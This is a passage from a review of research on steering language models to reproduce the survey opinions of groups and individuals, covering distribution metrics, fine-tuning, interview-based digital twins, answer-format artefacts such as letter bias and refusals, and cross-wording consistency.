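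The five strongest models matched specific groups less closely than the general population, scoring 1.3 to 4.6 points lower on the same questions. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and was only 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

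### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also train a model on the spread directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,362 survey questions, with about 70,000 pairings of a group and its answer distribution. They fine-tuned four models on the Pew questions in it, so that the next-token probabilities for the answer letters came closer to each group's real shares. They then tested the models on 22 groups, using OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. These are the average Wasserstein distances for the largest model, Llama-3-70B:

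| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best persona prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is the distance between the original respondents and a random sample drawn from them, so it shows roughly how close a prediction could get. The persona prompt closed 27 percent of the gap between the uniform guess and this limit on both surveys. Fine-tuning closed 57 percent on OpinionQA and 64 percent on the General Social Survey. The much smaller Llama-2-7B, once fine-tuned, had a distance of 0.106 on OpinionQA, which was better than the prompted Llama-3-70B.

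This training also avoids the conflict between percentages and behaviour, at least for multiple-choice questions, because it changes the probabilities the model samples its answers from. A population simulated by sampling those answers would have about the same spread of opinion as the researchers scored.

Suh and colleagues found that adding five example distributions to the prompt gave worse results on OpinionQA than the best persona prompt for all four models, contrary to what Meister and colleagues found. However, Suh and colleagues had the models write percentages after the examples but read the models' log-probabilities after the persona prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

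### Baselines

Whether a distance of 0.20 is a good result depends on the survey. A uniform guess was off by 0.381 on the political questions of Meister and colleagues but by only 0.223 on their book ratings. A model should at least beat the uniform guess, which uses no information about the group or the question.

The national average is a more demanding baseline for groups within a country. Suppose the nation splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent on a question, and women split 42, 30, 18 and 10. Repeating the national poll is off by 0.02 for women, so a model with a distance of 0.10 is less accurate than the poll. The national figures are a worse guide to the answers of Democrats and Republicans about guns, which are far apart. A model that can't beat the national average has not shown that it can distinguish the group from everyone else. None of the studies in this section report this baseline.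 The baseline requires a national poll on the same question, which a researcher piloting a new questionnaire won't have.

Comparing a steered model with its unsteered default shows the effect of steering, and this comparison revealed the harm from persona prompts on the book ratings. A small human sample is another useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to replace respondents with a model. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with World Values Survey respondents in four countries and found that a random sample of two people was more reliable than the synthetic data in most cases, even for small subgroups. This is an undemanding test, because two people can show very little of a group's spread.

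Finally, the survey itself has sampling error, which limits how well any model can score. If $n$ people answer and their true shares are $p_i$, the expected total variation distance between their answers and those true shares is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{\frac{2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\pi n}}.$$

With four equally popular answers, this is about 0.04 for 300 respondents and 0.16 for 18. The book dataset had only about 18 ratings per book from each group. Even a model that predicted the true tastes of Democrats perfectly would have scored around 0.15, compared with 0.207 for the best few-shot result and 0.223 for the uniform guess. This makes it hard to tell a good model from a uniform guess using the book ratings, and some of the apparent difficulty of steering models on taste in books comes from having so few ratings.

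## Can a model be steered to one person's views?

A model can match the spread of opinion in a group exactly and still be wrong about nearly half of its members. Suppose 60 percent of a group would answer "yes" to a question and 40 percent "no", and a model has to predict each member's answer knowing only which group they belong to. It could predict "yes" for everyone, or it could pick answers at random in the group's proportions:

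| | Members predicted correctly | Total variation distance from the group |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 60% | 0.4 |
| Random answers, 60% "yes" | 52% | 0 |

The random answers are right for 52 percent of the members ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$). They are better for simulating a survey, but the first method is better for an assistant meant to anticipate individual users. Neither method can exceed 60 percent accuracy without information that distinguishes one member from another.

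The share of a group that holds each view doesn't determine which views occur together in the same person. If 60 percent of a group wants stricter gun laws and 60 percent wants abortion to be legal, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could want both. A simulation could match both polls and still contain far too many or far too few people who hold both views.

### How much a person's background explains

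Most persona prompts describe people by demographic details, so they can work only as well as those details predict opinions. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this with regressions on ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Information about the raters, mostly demographic, explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variation in ratings. The texts themselves explained much more, but a large part of the variation remained unexplained. The regressions ignored combinations of rater details, such as being both young and religious, so these details may explain somewhat more than the regressions found.

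Votes were far easier to explain. In a survey about the 2012 US presidential election, personal details accounted for 72 percent of the variation in which candidate people chose, though these details included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

Adding personal details to prompts had modest and uneven effects on six models. GPT-4's predictions accounted for 56 percent of the variation in one set of toxicity ratings without the details and 53 percent with them. On survey questions, persona prompts worked better when the details were more closely related to people's answers. One model with 70 billion parameters captured 81 percent of the variation that a regression trained on people's real answers could capture. That model seems to have made good use of the details when they were informative, but even a better model can't predict people's answers well from uninformative details.

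### What past answers add

Knowing someone's ideology helps predict their opinions more on some topics than on others. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) compared pairs of OpinionQA respondents and counted two people as similar if 70 percent of their answers on a topic matched. On guns, 45 percent of all pairs were similar, compared with 53 percent of pairs with the same ideology. On political views, the figures were 16 and 38 percent.

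The researchers then had text-davinci-003 predict the answers of 100 people per topic, using different information about each person:

| Information in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| Three most relevant past answers | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 past answers | 51% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight most relevant past answers | 54% |

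Three relevant answers were as useful as a full demographic description plus up to 16 answers not selected for relevance. The researchers selected the relevant answers automatically, by how similar their wording and meaning were to the new question. The benefit varied by topic. On guns, accuracy rose from 51 percent with demographics and ideology to 63 percent with the eight past answers, but on automation it fell from 49 to 48 percent.

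Adding a person's past answers can also make a model's predictions worse. One respondent, a Black Protestant Democrat, had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. Given only the person's demographics and ideology, the model correctly predicted that they would call themselves a supporter of Black Lives Matter. With the past answer added, it predicted the opposite. Hwang and colleagues think the repeated phrase "does not describe me well" caused the error. The model may also have treated the rejection of one progressive label as a sign that the person would reject the others.

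A much longer list of past answers doesn't guarantee high accuracy. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) gave GPT-4o 200 statements of a person's values and had it predict which other statements the person would choose. GPT-4o was right 63.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent with no information about the person. Even the lower figure was better than random guessing, which suggests that GPT-4o's own preferences partly match those of people in general. Statements about happiness and ethical norms were easier to predict than statements about economic values.

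### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much richer information for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories, work, health, money, religion and politics. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

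To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They first used GPT-4o, and a 2026 revision of the paper repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5. The revision also tries prompts that contain the person's answers to other survey questions, with or without the interview.

People don't always give the same answer twice, and participants repeated only 79.5 percent of their own survey answers after two weeks. The researchers therefore also calculated a *normalized accuracy*, which divides the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

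$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the simulation}}{\text{consistency of the person}}.$$

With the interview, Opus 5.5 predicted 69.4 percent of the answers correctly, and $69.4 / 79.5 = 0.87$. This sounds as though the simulation was 87 percent of the way to being as good as the person's own repeated answers. But predicting the most common answer in the sample for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, which gives 0.75 on the same scale. The last column below measures progress from that guess to the retest instead:

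| | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The demographic prompt did barely better than ignoring who the person was. The interview helped substantially, but it closed half of the gap, not 87 percent. GPT-4o scored about four points lower than Opus 5.5 in each condition, and its demographic simulation scored 56.2 percent, which was worse than guessing the most common answer.

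The interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, it could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The model got most of the benefit from only part of each interview. When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

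Five of the researchers founded or hold equity in companies that simulate people. The study's design, data collection and first analyses predate these companies, but the revision does not.

### When dividing by consistency flatters a model

The division also raises models' scores on questions that people answer inconsistently. Suppose people repeat 90 percent of their answers to one set of questions and 60 percent to another. A model that gets 72 percent of the first set right has a normalized accuracy of 0.80, while one that gets only 54 percent of the second set right scores higher, at 0.90.

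A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so a retest isn't a strict upper limit. If someone answers "yes" 80 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, two of their answers will match only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68$ percent of the time. A model that always predicts "yes" for this person is right 80 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is $0.80 / 0.68 \approx 1.18$. The score exceeds 1 because the model always predicts the person's usual answer, while either answer in the retest may be the less usual one.

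Averaging the ratios can inflate the result further. On the personality questionnaire, Opus 5.5, given the interview and survey answers, had an average correlation of 0.86 with participants' answers, compared with 0.95 for the retest, but its average normalized score was 1.00. This is probably because the researchers calculated a ratio for each person before averaging, which gives a lot of weight to people who answered less consistently. If the model's correlation is 0.8 for two people whose retest correlations are 1.0 and 0.5, the ratios are 0.8 and 1.6, and their average is 1.2. The main text of the revised paper avoids these problems by reporting raw accuracy next to the retest.

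### Digital twins

In this research, a *digital twin* is a model that simulates one real person using extensive data about them. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for creating such twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, among other things. The researchers held back 88 questions from decision-making experiments and a pricing study, and had participants answer these again about two weeks after the last earlier session.

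The twins scored 71.7 percent, about 88 percent of the retest score of 81.7 percent. Toubia and colleagues quote a similar ratio, 85 percent, from the 2024 version of the interview study. But random guesses scored 59.2 percent, which is 72 percent of the retest score. The twins' score was only 56 percent of the way from the random score to the retest score.

Random guesses scored so well because this measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy is $1 - 1/6 = 0.83$. When people's answers are spread evenly along a scale, choosing the midpoint for everyone gives an accuracy of about 0.75.

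Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They then compared each person's answers with the twin's:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
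| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins given the full set of answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only the 14 demographic details. The full set did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who scored high on an outcome also had twins that scored high. But the correlation was still only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Inconsistent human answers can't fully explain such a low correlation, because on an outcome with a retest correlation of 0.5, a model that perfectly predicted everyone's stable views would still reach about 0.7.

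Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, partly because they calculate them across the questions that one person answered. Suppose nearly everyone rates honesty at about 5, thrift at about 3 and cheating at about 1. If a model predicts these three ratings for every person, its predictions will correlate strongly with each person's answers, even though they don't distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues calculate the correlation across people for one outcome at a time, so predicting the same answer for everyone doesn't raise the correlation.

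The different correlations don't explain everything, though. In the interview study, predicting the most common answer scored 59.3 percent, and no method that predicts the same answer for everyone could have done better. Opus 5.5 beat that score by 13.5 points and GPT-4o beat it by 9, so both must have distinguished between people. A more plausible explanation is that the questions in the interview study were closer to the information in the prompt. The General Social Survey covers religion, family and politics, as the interviews did, and the prompts with survey answers could include questions closely related to the target question. A prompt for predicting someone's view of premarital sex, for example, could include their view of sex between teenagers. Many of the 164 outcomes in the twin study had no closely related question among the 500 questions. Steering a model to one person's views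 therefore seems to work best on subjects that the person has already discussed.

### Views that belong to the same person

More information about each person also brought the combinations of views closer to those of real people, but they remained too predictable. Park and colleagues measured how strongly the answers to different survey questions were related, and how closely attitudes followed political ideology:

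| | Participants | Opus 5.5 with demographics | Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The simulated liberals and conservatives followed their ideologies too consistently, probably for the same reason that "yes" is the best prediction for everyone in the 60/40 example. When the model has no specific information about a person's view, it is sensible to guess the most likely answer given their ideology, but doing this for everyone removes most of the exceptions. So even the simulation that predicted 72.8 percent of individual answers correctly would produce an overly polarised population.

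This is also a problem for anyone simulating a single person. A persona prompt that includes only someone's demographics and ideology is most likely to be wrong about the views on which they disagree with their party. Getting those views right is a large part of the reason for adding more information.

### What an individual test needs

The prompt must not contain the test questions or near-duplicates of them. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and removed 27 survey questions. One asked whether the respondent's mother had worked for pay while the respondent was growing up, which the interviewer had asked in almost the same words.

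The answers used to test the model should ideally also come from a different day than the answers in the prompt. In the main results, both came from the same round of the study. When the researchers scored the predictions against the second round instead, accuracy fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent for prompts with the interview and survey answers, but hardly changed for prompts with demographics. Some of the original accuracy may therefore have reflected how people happened to answer that day.

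Retesting the same people on the same questions shows how much of the remaining error could be due to inconsistent answers. Retest results should be broken down by group, since some groups are more consistent than others. When given the interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5 was 5.2 points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst. The participants' own consistency also varied by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so the accuracy gap is not clear evidence that the model understands some groups less well. With demographics alone, the gap was 7.9 points, which is harder to explain by differences in consistency.

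Finally, the test needs a baseline from the person's group. The most common answer in the whole sample is the minimum, and a stronger baseline learns from other people's answers how demographics relate to each question. Park and colleagues built one by fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.5-27B, which reached 62.2 percent on people it hadn't seen in training. Measured from that baseline, Opus 5.5, given the interview and survey answers, closed 61 percent of the distance to the retest, instead of 67 percent. The same open model, fine-tuned with interviews and survey answers, reached 75.2 percent and closed 75 percent of that distance.

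Training such a baseline requires many people's answers to the test questions, which the maker of a personal assistant may not have. A prompt with only the person's demographics is a substitute that needs less data. In the twin study, a prompt with 14 of these details was almost as accurate as one with 500 answers.

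## How much of the score comes from the answer format?

Most steerability scores come from multiple-choice questions. A model may pick an answer because of its content, but it may also be reacting to the answer's letter, its place in the list, or the lack of an option to decline. These details affect human respondents too, so survey researchers treat the answer format as part of the measuring instrument. In language models, the effects can be strong enough to make a model appear to have an opinion.

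### A model that always picks "A"

Suppose a model answers "A" to every question, including Pew's question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. If A stands for "a great deal", the model's answer seems to indicate a strong link, but if a researcher reverses the options, the same answer seems to indicate none. The table applies OpinionQA's alignment formula to this model and two invented groups, one with fairly spread-out opinions (40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across the four options) and one with lopsided opinions (70, 20, 10 and 0 percent).

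| Order of options | Model's apparent opinion | Alignment with spread-out group | Alignment with lopsided group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Reversed | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Average of these two | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

A model that always picks A, regardless of what the answer says, matches the lopsided group better when the answers are in their original order. Averaged over all 24 orders, it matches the spread-out group better, because each answer is labeled A in 6 of them and is therefore picked equally often.

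Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, looked for this behaviour in 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs, and read the probabilities of the answer letters. For a question with $k$ options, they defined

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

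where $P(\text{A})$ is the average probability of the letter A over random orders of the options. The model in the example has an A-bias of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. It persisted when the researchers moved the letter A to other places in the list, so it wasn't just a preference for the first option.

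Once the researchers averaged over the orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, whatever the model's size. Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Near-uniform answers match evenly split groups best, as with OLMo and Mongolia. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the OpinionQA surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, on lower incomes, or Protestant or Catholic. These groups' answers are closer to uniform than those of other groups in the same categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, have the least uniform answers in their categories. *An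 Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a related problem in which the models' scores for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every scale.

However, a uniform average doesn't show how a model answers in any one order of the options. A model that always picks A could produce it, as could one that gives every option 25 percent each time. The census questions also cover things like the respondent's sex and health insurance, which a model without a persona can't sensibly answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that steered models also move toward uniform answers.

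### Order and wording

The answer position that models prefer varies between studies, so there is no standard correction to subtract from the score. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) found that all the models tested favoured the last option listed, although larger models were more robust.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. It either reversed the answer scale or changed whether the model replied with an option's number or its text. Both changes altered the answers of all five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the data. An auditor who compared two models using different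 answer formats could easily mistake such a shift for a cultural difference.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), flipping the scale moved average answers by about 0.20, although the researchers suspect this was partly due to their small model, Phi-3-mini. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options changed a summary score only from 0.570 to 0.584, but larger shifts on individual questions can cancel out in a summary score.

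The sentence that introduces the options also affects the score. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave two models the Political Compass test with ten versions of this sentence. When asked how it "perceives" each proposition, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one. When asked to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. It agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under some versions and disagreed with them under others.

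Debevc and colleagues estimate that switching one economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social answer. Two economic switches would therefore move a model's score about as far as the "right-authoritarian" label moved Llama-3.1-8B's in the 2024 persona experiment.

### Freedom to decline

The Political Compass has four answer options, none of them neutral. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 language model studies and found that 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. When they gave ten models the four options without an instruction to pick one, a Mistral model picked one for 76 percent of the propositions, the highest rate of the ten, while three of the four GPT models never did.

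The researchers then read 100 of the replies that made no valid choice. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't hold or express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. So forcing a choice mostly makes the model take a position where it would otherwise have discussed both sides. The effect also varies by model. When told that the user would lose their job if it didn't choose, GPT-3.5 gave answers, but the Llama 2 models stopped giving valid ones. GPT-4 rarely chose an option under any of the prompts.

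Next, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model had to take a clear stance in their own words, for instance in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any. The free-text prompts also demanded a stance, so these reversals come from the change of format and not from a freedom to stay neutral. The models are from 2023, but Dierking and colleagues still found differences between the two formats in 2026.

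Adding a neutral option can remove an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices to argue that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues tested the same 11 countries in pairs, GPT-4o ranked some above others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that had one. The model may still have a slight leaning that a forced choice reveals and a neutral option hides. But a leaning that disappears whenever the model can decline to choose is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody forces it to choose.

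### First tokens and written answers

Rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters so they add up to 100 percent can hide refusals. Suppose a model puts 96 percent probability on "I", the start of "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that", 3 percent on A and 1 percent on B. Rescaling turns this into an opinion of 75 percent for A and 25 percent for B, even though the model nearly always declines.

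In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the option letter a model was most likely to output first with the answer in its full reply. They tested six models on 414 OpinionQA questions, presenting each question's options in ten random orders. The two answers differed 66 percent of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13 percent for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but a considerable part remained when they were excluded.

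An example in the prompt can also shift the first token. When the prompt showed the answer layout with a dummy question and "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's most likely first letter was C about 85 percent of the time. When the prompt simply told the model to start its answer with a letter, the figure was 32 percent. The answers in the full replies were spread more evenly.

Written answers changed less than first letters across the ten orders in five of the six models. Some of that stability may come from refusals, since a model that declines every time is consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its text. The first-token method may therefore be adequate for a model whose first token reliably matches its written answer. Researchers can check this by generating full replies to a sample of questions.

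The score can also depend on whether the model explains itself before it answers. Khan and colleagues had models compare job application letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for an explanation before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77, but shifted the preference on power distance, which concerns acceptance of hierarchy, by only 0.015.

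### Saying "yes"

The response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in personality questionnaires may also affect agree/disagree opinion items. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions in a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds free-text answers to its five-point scales for this reason.

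The one-way reversals that Röttger and colleagues found could come from a tendency to agree too readily in multiple choice or from a tendency to disagree when writing an opinion piece. The experiment can't separate the two.

The answer format affects the score most directly when the score is a count of "yes" answers. *Political Plasticity* (2026) steers models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini and measures their ideology with two indices of freedom, in which each "yes" counts toward more freedom. A steering prompt that only made a model say "yes" more often would raise both indices. If half the items were reversed, the extra "yes" answers would roughly cancel out.

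### Do the artefacts cancel when a model is steered?

A natural defence is that the default and steered answers share the same format, so comparing them removes its effect. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be the scores the model would get without any artefact, before and after steering, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be what the format adds. The measured gain is

$$(t_1 + b_1) - (t_0 + b_0) = (t_1 - t_0) + (b_1 - b_0).$$

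The artefact cancels only if steering leaves it unchanged and it adds the same amount to both scores.

Even a constant preference for a letter can fail the last condition, because probabilities can't go above 100 percent. Suppose a persona raises the log odds of answer A over answer B by 1, and a fixed bias toward the letter A adds 2:

| | Default share of A | Steered share of A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
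| No letter bias | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Constant letter bias | 88% | 95% | 7 points |

The persona adds 1 to the log odds in both rows, but the gain in percentage points is less than a third as large with the bias. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures persona effects in log odds, using pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. Its main result for OLMo-3 is that training changes some persona effects more than others, in ways that carry over to new questions. This result also held when the answers were reversed. But alignment and total variation are calculated from probabilities, so a constant bias can distort both.

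The bias can also change with the prompt. One of Santurkar and colleagues' three steering prompts included an earlier survey question already answered with a party. If that answer includes a letter, a model may copy the letter as well as the politics, as Llama 2 did with C. Part of the apparent difference between a Democrat and a Republican would then come from the letters next to the two parties. Shuffling the options in the earlier question would test this. However, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found substantial order effects both with persona prompts and in a model fine-tuned to represent groups. The effects didn't differ systematically between the two methods, so the researchers attribute them to the underlying model. Some of the order effect may therefore cancel out when groups are compared.

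Refusals are less likely to cancel out. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 16 open models classify texts with and without one of 15 personas. When judging whether comments were offensive, Gemma 2 9B refused 13 percent of the time with a persona and almost never without one. For Llama 3 8B, the rates were 23 and 9 percent. Averaged over models and tasks, refusal rates ranged from about 4 percent with the persona of an able-bodied person to 15 percent with that of a Black person. The newest Llama and Qwen models in the study hardly ever refused.

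These rates may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal, and many persona prompts began with "Would a…", which can be answered with "No." The tasks were also classifications, not opinion questions. On opinion questions, a persona could just as well reduce refusals, because a model that would otherwise reply that it has no opinions can report the persona's.

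Dropping refusals from the analysis can raise a model's score even when its remaining answers stay the same. In a hypothetical example, a model averages 0.85 on 70 easy questions and 0.70 on 30 sensitive ones, or 0.805 overall. If a persona makes it refuse the sensitive questions and changes nothing else, its average over the questions it still answers is 0.85, an apparent gain of 0.045.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses matched prompts with and without a persona, extracts the answers the same way for both, and reports how many personas got valid answers. Readers can therefore see whether the two conditions differ in missing answers, but can't rule out a difference in bias toward particular answer letters.

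### Steering toward countries

Khan and colleagues also tested steering by telling the five models to answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries would. The average distance between the models' answers and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of two countries. When an automatic method optimised the prompt using human answers to half the questions, the ratio fell to 1.94. Even then, a country's answers were closer on average to another country's answers than to the steered models' answers.

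This is strong evidence that the models didn't reproduce national averages, but weaker evidence that they failed to portray people from those countries. GlobalOpinionQA records each country's answers as percentages, so the human side of the comparison is presumably an average. Suppose two countries average 0.45 and 0.50 on a question. They differ by only 0.05, but a model that has to pick one of four options will miss the first country's average by at least 0.12, because the closest option is 0.33. A real citizen choosing from the same options would miss by at least as much. The test also had no unsteered condition, so the results don't establish whether steering helped.

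In another test, the researchers grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then repeated the grouping with only some of the dimensions. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same happened with the human data, so the result is a reason to test more topics, not evidence of a flaw in the models. Each model also portrayed a different fifth of the countries, so differences between models are mixed with differences between countries.

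### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the options | Letter and position bias | 2 runs for a reversal, 24 for every order of four options |
| Reverse half the items | Yes-bias | New items, which lack human answers |
| Use several templates | Dependence on one wording | One full run per template |
| Code free-text replies | First-token errors and forced choices | Longer replies, plus a tested coder |
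| Report refusal rates | Answers missing from one condition | Almost nothing |

Each added variation multiplies the number of answers needed. A test with 500 questions, 22 groups and one default condition needs 11,500 answers. Asking each question in four answer orders and five templates raises that to 230,000. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used every order for questions with up to six answer options, but only up to 50 orders for OpenAI's models because of the price. Studies that sample repeatedly can instead flip the scale in half of the samples, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* does, which requires no extra answers. Reversal also keeps a scale such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" in a natural order, whereas a random order scrambles it. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) automates reordering, relabelling and rephrasing, so the remaining expense is mostly computing.

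Averaging over answer orders removes the bias but can't recover an opinion the model never expressed. The model that always picks A averages 25 percent for each answer. Studies should therefore report both the average and how much the answers changed between orders.

*Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that free-text replies and reasoning models took orders of magnitude more computing time than reading first tokens. Researchers also need to check how free-text replies are coded. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand to train and test a classifier that reached 99 percent accuracy, while simple text matching reached 55 percent. A version trained on 80 labelled replies reached 96 percent, so a small study may not need thousands. Coding can also discard information. The classifier that Röttger and colleagues used recorded whether a text expressed agreement or disagreement,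 but not how strongly.

### Matched human data

One argument for multiple choice is that no other format has human answers to compare against, which is largely true of existing opinion data. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that most studies have models pick an option or give a score, and often compare the results with population surveys. But this argument doesn't apply to the Political Compass, which has no representative human sample. Bernardelle and colleagues defend its fixed answers as a way to make consistent comparisons at scale, since each model in their study had to give 12.4 million answers.

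Using the same format for people and models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. People tend to favour options near the start of a list, while the models Rupprecht and colleagues tested favoured the end, so the same questionnaire can bias their answers in opposite directions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that similar answer distributions are not evidence that people and models reach their answers in the same way.

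Researchers can still use the human survey data if the model replies in its own words instead of choosing a letter, and a coder then matches each reply to one of the survey's options, as Wang and colleagues did with OpinionQA. The comparison isn't exact, because the people surveyed chose from a list. Researchers could measure how much this difference matters by having a small sample of people answer the same questions in their own words and coding their replies the same way. If a persona moves the model's coded replies about as far toward the answers of the group it describes as it moves the multiple-choice answers, the gain probably doesn't come from the format.

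## Do steered values hold across wordings, topics and languages?

A persona prompt that works in one test may stop working when the wording, topic or language changes. Researchers check this by giving a model separate prompts, each in a new conversation, and comparing the answers.

*Paraphrase consistency* means the answers stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. One measure is the total variation distance between the answer distributions under two wordings, averaged over questions. The average is 0 if rewording doesn't change the distributions.

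*Rank-order consistency* means that a model's values keep the same order of priority in different contexts, such as work and family. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $d_i$ is how many places value $i$ moves. Suppose a model at work ranks equality, loyalty, security, tradition and power in that order. In family matters it swaps the top two and the bottom two. Four values have moved one place each, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

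*Cross-language consistency* means that steering has the same effect in another language. If $s_L^+$ and $s_L^-$ are a model's scores under two opposed prompts in language $L$, the ratio

$$r_L = \frac{s_L^+ - s_L^-}{s_{\text{English}}^+ - s_{\text{English}}^-}$$

compares the effect with the one in English. A model that moves between 2 and 4 in English but only between 3 and 4 in Chinese has a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the same answers, because a move from 1 to 3 is as long as a move from 3 to 5.

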